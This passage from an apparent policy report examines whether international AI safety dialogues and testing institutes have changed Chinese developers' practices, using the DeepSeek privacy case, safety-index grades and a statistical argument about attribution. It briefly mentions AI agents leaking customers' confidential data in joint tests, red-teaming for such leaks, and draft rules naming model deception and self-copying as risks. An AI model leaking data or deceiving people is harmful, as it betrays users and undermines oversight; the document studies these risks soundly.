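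The findings would matter more if buyers had to act on them. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted in June that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI. If regulators told British banks to use only models that had passed certain tests before release, Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 has struggled to win customers in banking, would have a commercial reason to give the institute early access to its models.

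### Testing agents for data leaks

The Singaporean and Korean institutes have jointly tested whether AI agents can do routine jobs, such as customer service and office work, without leaking confidential data, a question that matters more directly to business customers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that across 12 realistic tasks, agents sometimes finished the job but mishandled data along the way. For example, a test that checked only whether an agent answered a customer's question correctly would pass an agent that also showed her somebody else's address.

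The institutes' public summary doesn't name the models or their developers, so readers can't tell from it whether any were Chinese, let alone whether a company fixed anything afterwards. Leaving out the names makes sense in a study of testing methods, but it also protects developers from public embarrassment over bad results.

Singapore can also organise testing in regional languages. Its 2026 red-teaming challenge brought together participants from 14 countries to look for data leaks in AI applications, in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protections across languages. A Chinese developer that wants customers across Southeast Asia could use such tests, and may find it hard to assemble the same range of testers itself. Singapore could offer the tests in return for access or published results.

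### Singapore as a base and a customer

Singapore's commercial position gives it more to bargain with than would be expected from its population. TikTok has one of its two headquarters there, and Chinese technology firms use the city to reach the rest of Southeast Asia. Both Washington and Beijing are looking for AI partners in the region, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026).

Singapore is also a prominent user of Chinese models. In late 2025 AI Singapore, the national research programme, released a version of SEA-LION, its family of language models for Southeast Asia, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba gained a respected public user, but there is no public sign that Singapore asked for safety testing in exchange. Singapore had little to bargain with, because Qwen's weights were free to download. AI Singapore did not need Alibaba's permission and had no licence fee to withhold.

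Singapore's main guidance on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, came out in January 2026, months before the second Singapore meeting and its companion report. The framework is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit what those agents can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. A Singaporean bank that followed it might ask Alibaba Cloud for tighter permissions or better logs. Alibaba already sells these and could supply them without changing how it tests or releases Qwen.

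None of this is a safety condition on Chinese developers. Singapore could create one fairly easily, for instance by requiring any model used in a public service to pass its institute's data-leak test. The government might hesitate, because Singapore attracts foreign companies partly by being easy to do business with. But a modest test for public contracts would fit Teo's claim that safety is part of Singapore's appeal.

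### Small markets, open weights and retaliation

A company can leave a small market, as DeepSeek tried to do in Italy. According to Christakis and Raj, DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model, even as Western regulators increased their scrutiny. They cite Microsoft research that puts its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. A developer with so many users elsewhere can do without a country that makes demands of it. South Korea still got the corrections it wanted, which suggests that a medium-sized market is enough when the demand is easy to meet, though it would probably not be enough to make DeepSeek give up a release.

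Open weights are a more basic problem, because governments can restrict access to an app much more easily than to a model that anyone can download. While DeepSeek's app was unavailable in Korean app stores, Korean companies could still download its models and run them on their own computers. The commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, called using open-source models "something to be encouraged", as long as the authorities watched for security concerns, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*.

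From a privacy regulator's point of view he was right, because a company that runs the model itself sends no prompts to China. For catastrophic risk, though, private copies are the main problem because they increase the risk of misuse.

A state could still use its market to influence an open-weight release, but it would have to act before the weights were out. It could let a developer sell its paid service only if the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. This would work better on companies that earn money abroad from their own services than on those that mostly give models away, because the first group has more sales to lose. If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba in keeping their larger models private, the host countries will have more influence through their markets.

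Beijing could also retaliate. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China restricted group tours to the country and Korean businesses in China suffered. The DeepSeek case provoked no comparable reaction. According to CADE, China's foreign ministry stressed its commitment to data privacy and denied requiring companies to collect data illegally. It probably helped that the commission was applying a general privacy law, under which it had also investigated Apple and Meta. A rule aimed only at Chinese models, or one that delayed a flagship release, might provoke a much stronger reaction.

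### Whether hosting helps a regulator

The DeepSeek case offers a small precedent for turning an agreed text into a requirement. During the inspection, DeepSeek agreed to follow protective measures that Korean authorities had recommended to AI companies in 2024, before its app arrived in the country. These include telling users clearly how their data is processed for AI training. Officials had no leverage over DeepSeek when they wrote the measures, but gained it when the company wanted to return to the app stores.

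Test methods from a scientific dialogue could follow the same route. South Korea's AI Framework Act, which was due to take effect on 22 January 2026, places transparency and safety duties on AI providers. It also covers acts abroad that affect Korean users, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*. An official applying the law could borrow a method from the joint agent tests, or turn one of the Singapore Consensus's research topics into a test once the science was ready. The pressure to comply would come from the law, but a Chinese company would find it harder to dismiss such a test as a foreign trade barrier because experts from China's CAICT and South Korea's institute both contributed to the Consensus.

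Enforcement and testing can also make a host look partisan. Britain tested Kimi K3 jointly with an American government centre at about the time a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. Moonshot could reasonably conclude that British testers were helping to build an American case against it, and keep its engineers away from the next meeting in London. If Britain wants Moonshot's cooperation, it might do better to test the company's models alone or with Singapore, and to show Moonshot the results before publishing them.

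South Korea's experience suggests that the conflict is manageable. Its action against DeepSeek in spring 2025 did not stop CAICT from contributing to the same text as the Korean institute a year later. The privacy commission itself hosted the Global Privacy Assembly, an international meeting of data protection authorities, in Seoul in 2025, according to its website. But that was a meeting of regulators, who have less to fear than a company deciding whether to send an engineer.

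South Korea probably also benefits from having one body enforce privacy law and another test AI systems. These roles are less separate in Singapore, where IMDA, the agency behind the scientific meetings, also regulates telecoms and media and published the guidance on agents. If Singapore ever sets conditions for access to its market, IMDA will need to tell participants plainly whether officials can use what they say at a meeting in a later inspection.

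## What Chinese developers have changed, and whether the dialogues can explain it

South Korea's privacy commission could name the settings that DeepSeek changed and date most of the changes. Nobody can yet name and date changes that resulted from a scientific dialogue. Anyone who tries has to start with what Chinese developers do about dangerous capabilities, outside testing and incidents. Outsiders learn this mostly from the reports companies publish with their models and from the few groups that grade those reports.

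### What nine companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The institute had a member in the secretariat of Singapore's 2026 meeting. Its staff reviewed model reports, research papers and policies available up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Zhipu replied, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported.

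The table covers the four large Chinese companies that had a contributor in Singapore in 2026 and five well-known developers that did not. "Not rated" means only that the company is not in the index.

| Company | Named in Singapore, 2026 | Signed Seoul commitments | Dangerous-capability tests published | Risk thresholds published | Outside testing before release | Own policy on reporting incidents |
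|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | No | None (Qwen 3.5 Max) | None | None reported | None listed |
| Ant Group | Yes | No | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Huawei | Yes | No | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None (V4) | None | None reported | None listed |
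| MiniMax | No | Yes | Not rated | None by December 2025 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Tencent | No | No | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | One hacking benchmark, not used as a risk test (GLM-5) | None | None, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |

The MiniMax entry on thresholds comes from METR's list of published frameworks, and the entry on Zhipu's reporting policy comes from Zhipu's answers to the institute's 2025 survey. The institute examined the models in brackets. Alibaba and Zhipu had both moved on to newer models by August.

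A dangerous-capability test asks whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Meta, for example, published a report on its tests of Muse Spark's skills in chemistry and biology. It found that, without safeguards, the model met the company's "high risk" threshold. It then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", low enough for release. Because the report sets out these steps, readers can dispute each one. The institute found nothing comparable for DeepSeek V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max in any area it examined, including weapons, hacking and deception.

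Zhipu's February 2026 technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a model looks for security flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to help assess hacking risk. Zhipu draws no conclusion about risk from the score, so the institute didn't count it as a risk test. The index also records that Zhipu ran its final safety evaluations on the same version of GLM-5 that it released. The company therefore seems to run safety evaluations, but it has published no details of them.

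Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. None of the three companies has a public programme that pays outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards.

The column on incidents leaves out a legal duty. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers unlawful content must remove it, retrain the model if necessary and report it to the authorities. This duty predates both Singapore meetings and concerns content rather than catastrophic events.

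Some of the gaps are also common outside China. None of the nine companies in the index reported that independent experts had reviewed its safety evaluations, and none had run a controlled trial to test whether its rated model made people better at causing harm. France's Mistral discloses about as little as DeepSeek.

### The scores and how much they mean

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could weigh the index's 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

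Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, both a D-. DeepSeek scored 0.47, an F. Even the top scorer, Anthropic, got 2.66, a C+. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment and on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that people might be unable to control. Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, with a C- each. Reviewers found that Alibaba's models performed better than expected on safety benchmarks, and credited the company with being open about signs of misalignment in its models.

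Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), The Independent reported. Cumming (2025) announced that edition on 2 December 2025 in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. By the following summer's edition, Zhipu had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Five of eight companies failed on existential safety in the winter edition, and six of nine did in the summer edition.

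A lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company became less careful. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions. Reviewers may also have expected more of the companies as their models became more capable.

Several of the reviewers have ties to the dialogues. Stuart Russell helped found IDAIS and sat on Singapore's 2026 steering committee with another reviewer, Tegan Maharaj. Yi Zeng was China's nominee to the British-commissioned report. The grades show little sign that these ties made the reviewers generous to companies that join such meetings.

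A more serious problem is that the index depends on what companies publish. A developer that tests carefully but doesn't publish the results can look much like one that doesn't test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this, and adds that each Chinese company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than leadership of its own.

The summer index is most useful here as a baseline. The institute stopped collecting evidence 15 days after Singapore's second meeting ended, too soon for that meeting to have had much effect on the companies' grades.

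It does allow a rough check on the first meeting, 13 months earlier. No commercial developer from mainland China contributed to that meeting, but eight people from Tsinghua did, and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua. If ideas pass easily from professors to companies, one would expect them to reach Zhipu. More than a year later, the company had published no thresholds and commissioned no outside tests before release. This is modest evidence that ideas don't pass quickly from professors to companies.

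### Changes before and after the meetings

| Change | Date | Timing against the meetings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek let Korean users refuse training on their prompts | March 2025 | A month before Singapore's first meeting | The Korean privacy commission |
| Zhipu's chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence | October 2025 | 19 months after he signed the Beijing red lines | His own views, perhaps shaped by the dialogues |
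| ByteDance paused the global launch of Seedance | Early 2026 | Before Singapore's second meeting | Legal threats from film studios |
| Thirteen companies signed the AIIA's pledge on AI agents | February 2026 | Three months before Singapore's second meeting | Officials' calls for self-regulation |
| DeepSeek described adjustable sandboxes for agents | April 2026 | Weeks before Singapore's second meeting | Ordinary engineering |
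| 31 companies signed a pact on agents and personal data | July 2026 | Two months after Singapore's second meeting | Routine use of industry pacts in China |
| Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks | August 2026 | Four months after the London IDAIS meeting, three after Singapore | Unclear |
| Alibaba kept its larger Qwen 4 model private | After July 2026 | After Singapore's second meeting | Possibly revenue |

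Only the last three changes came after Singapore's second meeting, and the pact on personal data has little to do with catastrophic risk.

In October 2025 Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. According to the index, nobody else in the corporate leadership of the nine rated companies has signed. This is the second demanding text Zhang has signed, and conversations at the Beijing dialogue in 2024 may well have contributed to his decision. But Zhipu has published no thresholds, so his signature is poor evidence of what the company does.

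Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 is probably the best candidate for a decision influenced by a dialogue. It came four months after the London IDAIS statement proposed hacking thresholds that could trigger such a delay, and Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist had both signed earlier IDAIS statements.

But Zhipu had plenty of other reasons to think about hacking that summer. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic restricted access to it. After its June action against Fable 5, the American government also restricted OpenAI's Sol. Chinese experts had noticed Mythos too, and the Beijing think tank CICIR pointed to it in its May essay, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Zhipu could have been copying its American rivals, and announcing that a model is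 too good at hacking to release straight away is also a good way to advertise it.

The case for influence would be stronger if Zhipu published the threshold that GLM-5.3 crossed and that threshold resembled the London proposal. It would be weaker if Zhipu had set the threshold before April.

### Companies that were already interested in safety

Companies choose whether to attend these meetings, and those that do may have already cared about safety. Alibaba was on the attendance list for Bletchley Park in 2023, and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. If Alibaba publishes its first biology tests in 2027, an existing interest in safety might explain both the tests and its participation at Bletchley and Singapore.

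Attendance at one meeting is a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety, because companies seem to pick the forms of engagement that suit them. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey, but had no contributor in Singapore. Alibaba had a contributor there, but neither signed the commitments nor answered the survey. Their overall scores were almost the same before the second meeting could have changed anything.

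Comparing each company with its own earlier record would partly solve this problem. If Alibaba's disclosures improve between June 2026 and June 2027 and Zhipu's do not, their different starting attitudes are less likely to fully explain the result. But the index covers only one Chinese company that was named in Singapore, and it may soon cover fewer Chinese companies. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose companies for the summer edition, and the institute planned to keep DeepSeek for only one more edition.

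A host could get better evidence by choosing guests at random when too many want to come. Suppose eight Chinese companies wanted to send a safety engineer to a meeting in Singapore that had room for four. If the organisers drew lots, the companies that missed out would have been just as keen to come as those that attended, so a later difference between the groups would be easier to attribute to the meeting. Eight companies would still be a very small sample, but repeating the draw every year would help. However, few hosts would be willing to turn away a company as large as ByteDance because it lost a draw.

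### Rules, customers and rivals

Chinese companies have strong reasons to follow domestic rules. If they break Chinese law, they can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service, or removal from app stores.

No binding national rule in China explicitly deals with frontier risks yet, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a draft standard from Shanghai lists several of the dangers that foreign scientists discuss with their Chinese colleagues:

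- writing malicious software
- helping to develop biological or chemical weapons
- deceiving people
- copying or improving itself

Companies often prepare for Chinese standards that are still drafts. If Tencent began testing for these abilities next year, an observer in Singapore might attribute the change to the Consensus when Tencent was preparing for a Chinese inspection.

The draft may help to separate the two explanations. It lists all these dangers, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. A company that added hacking tests might just be preparing for the standard. If it also added biology tests, which go beyond what the draft requires, that would be somewhat better evidence that it had other reasons.

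Chinese developers also help write the rules. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, though the standard doesn't mention frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft the compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content. When a company follows a standard it helped draft, its engineers may have been persuaded of the practice years earlier, during the drafting in China.

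Law also helps explain why American companies disclose more. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, some not yet in force, requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. Much of the gap between the Chinese and American reports may therefore have little to do with who attended which meetings.

Customers also push for some of the same practices, such as keeping records of what agents do. Pressure from rivals is more mixed. Leading American companies publish more tests than before, but the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. A Chinese developer that copies them might publish a better safety report but promise less.

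### How soon an effect could appear

By late November 2026, only about six months had passed since Singapore's second meeting, and the text had come out in July. How long to wait for a change depends on the practice. A company could arrange an outside test within weeks. It would need longer to agree on risk thresholds, because managers would have to decide what they were prepared to give up. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has to wait for the next big training run.

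Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two months after the meeting, so the model's training was probably complete or nearly complete when the meeting took place. It would be unreasonable to count unfiltered training data in K3 against Singapore, even if Moonshot had sent someone.

The timing also allows a rival explanation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May produced an agreement to restart official talks on AI. The Singapore meeting began three days later. If Chinese companies became more careful that summer, they may have been responding to their own government's renewed interest in AI safety rather than to the Singapore meeting, and the timing alone could not show which.

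### Policies that nobody follows

Studies of influence tend to count published policies because they are easier to find than changes in practice. In a table like the one above, xAI would get a "yes" for publishing thresholds, but the index's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI would also get a "yes" for using several outside testers, but their tests finished only after staff had been using the model widely inside the company.

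Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 over a dangerous ability but hadn't published a threshold, so it gets no credit in the table for the delay, even though xAI's policy doesn't guarantee that xAI would do the same. A host that wants to know whether a company has changed should ask which releases it has delayed, restricted or cancelled, and why, because the answers would be harder to fake than a policy document, though also harder to get.

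### Four attenders out of nine

Four of the nine companies in the table had a contributor in Singapore. If four of the nine publish biology tests with their models by the end of 2027, how many companies would have to be in both groups to suggest that taking part had an effect?

Suppose first that attendance made no difference, and that each company was equally likely to be among the four adopters. There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine. The number of those ways that include exactly *k* attenders is

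C(4, *k*) × C(5, 4 − *k*),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The first term counts the ways to pick *k* of the four attenders, and the second counts the ways to fill the remaining places from the five companies that stayed away.

| Attenders among the four adopters | Number of ways | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4% |
| 1 | 40 | 32% |
| 2 | 60 | 48% |
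| 3 | 20 | 16% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8% |

If all four attenders adopted the tests and nobody else did, the pattern would be hard to dismiss, because chance alone would produce it once in 126 times. One company's decision could weaken that evidence considerably. If Moonshot adopted the tests instead of Huawei, three of the four adopters would still be attenders, but chance would produce a result at least that favourable 21 times in 126, or one time in six.

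Fewer adopters make the problem worse. If only two companies adopted the tests and both had been in Singapore, the probability would again be one in six. If three adopted them and all three had been there, it would be about one in 21.

Checking many practices also raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance. Someone who checked four unrelated practices, each with four adopters, would have about an even chance of finding at least one where three or more of the adopters were attenders, and might be tempted to write about only that one.

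Even the one-in-126 result would rule out only chance, because the calculation treats the nine companies as interchangeable when they differ in size. The four that attended, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, are all large, established companies. Among the five that stayed away, only Tencent is similar, and the others are start-ups. Suppose biology tests are so expensive that only the five large companies adopt them. The adopters would be the four attenders plus Tencent, a pattern that chance would produce only 4% of the time. This would look like good evidence of Singapore's influence, although company size would explain all of it.

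### Evidence that would be harder to explain away

With so few companies, one well-documented case could be better evidence than any count. The simplest case would be a company naming a meeting as its reason for a change. No such case is known for the Singapore Consensus, the IDAIS statements or the International AI Safety Report, although a citation in a Chinese technical report would be easy to miss.

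An employee's account would also help, particularly if it included the name of a test or the date of a decision. No current or former employee of a Chinese developer appears to have given one publicly. This silence is weaker evidence against the dialogues' influence than it would be at a university, where a professor has good reason to cite the workshop where she got an idea. A Chinese company that has just made its model safer would probably rather credit its own engineers or Chinese policy than a meeting abroad.

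Zhipu's use of CyberGym shows that a Chinese developer will adopt a public benchmark that an American rival also uses. Zhipu adopted it before Singapore's second meeting. If another company adopts a well-known test, published research will usually be enough to explain the choice. Better evidence of the dialogues' influence would be a company adopting a procedure that first appeared in a jointly written text and has unusual details the company was unlikely to come up with on its own.

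Singapore's 2026 text may not be distinctive enough for its influence on developers to be traced. Zhipu claimed in 2025 that it already did the kind of harmful-retraining test the text recommends, so publishing one now wouldn't show that Singapore's second meeting had influenced the company. Tests from Alibaba or ByteDance would be better evidence, especially if their reports used the Consensus's terms and their contributors could explain how the idea reached the people who test the models.
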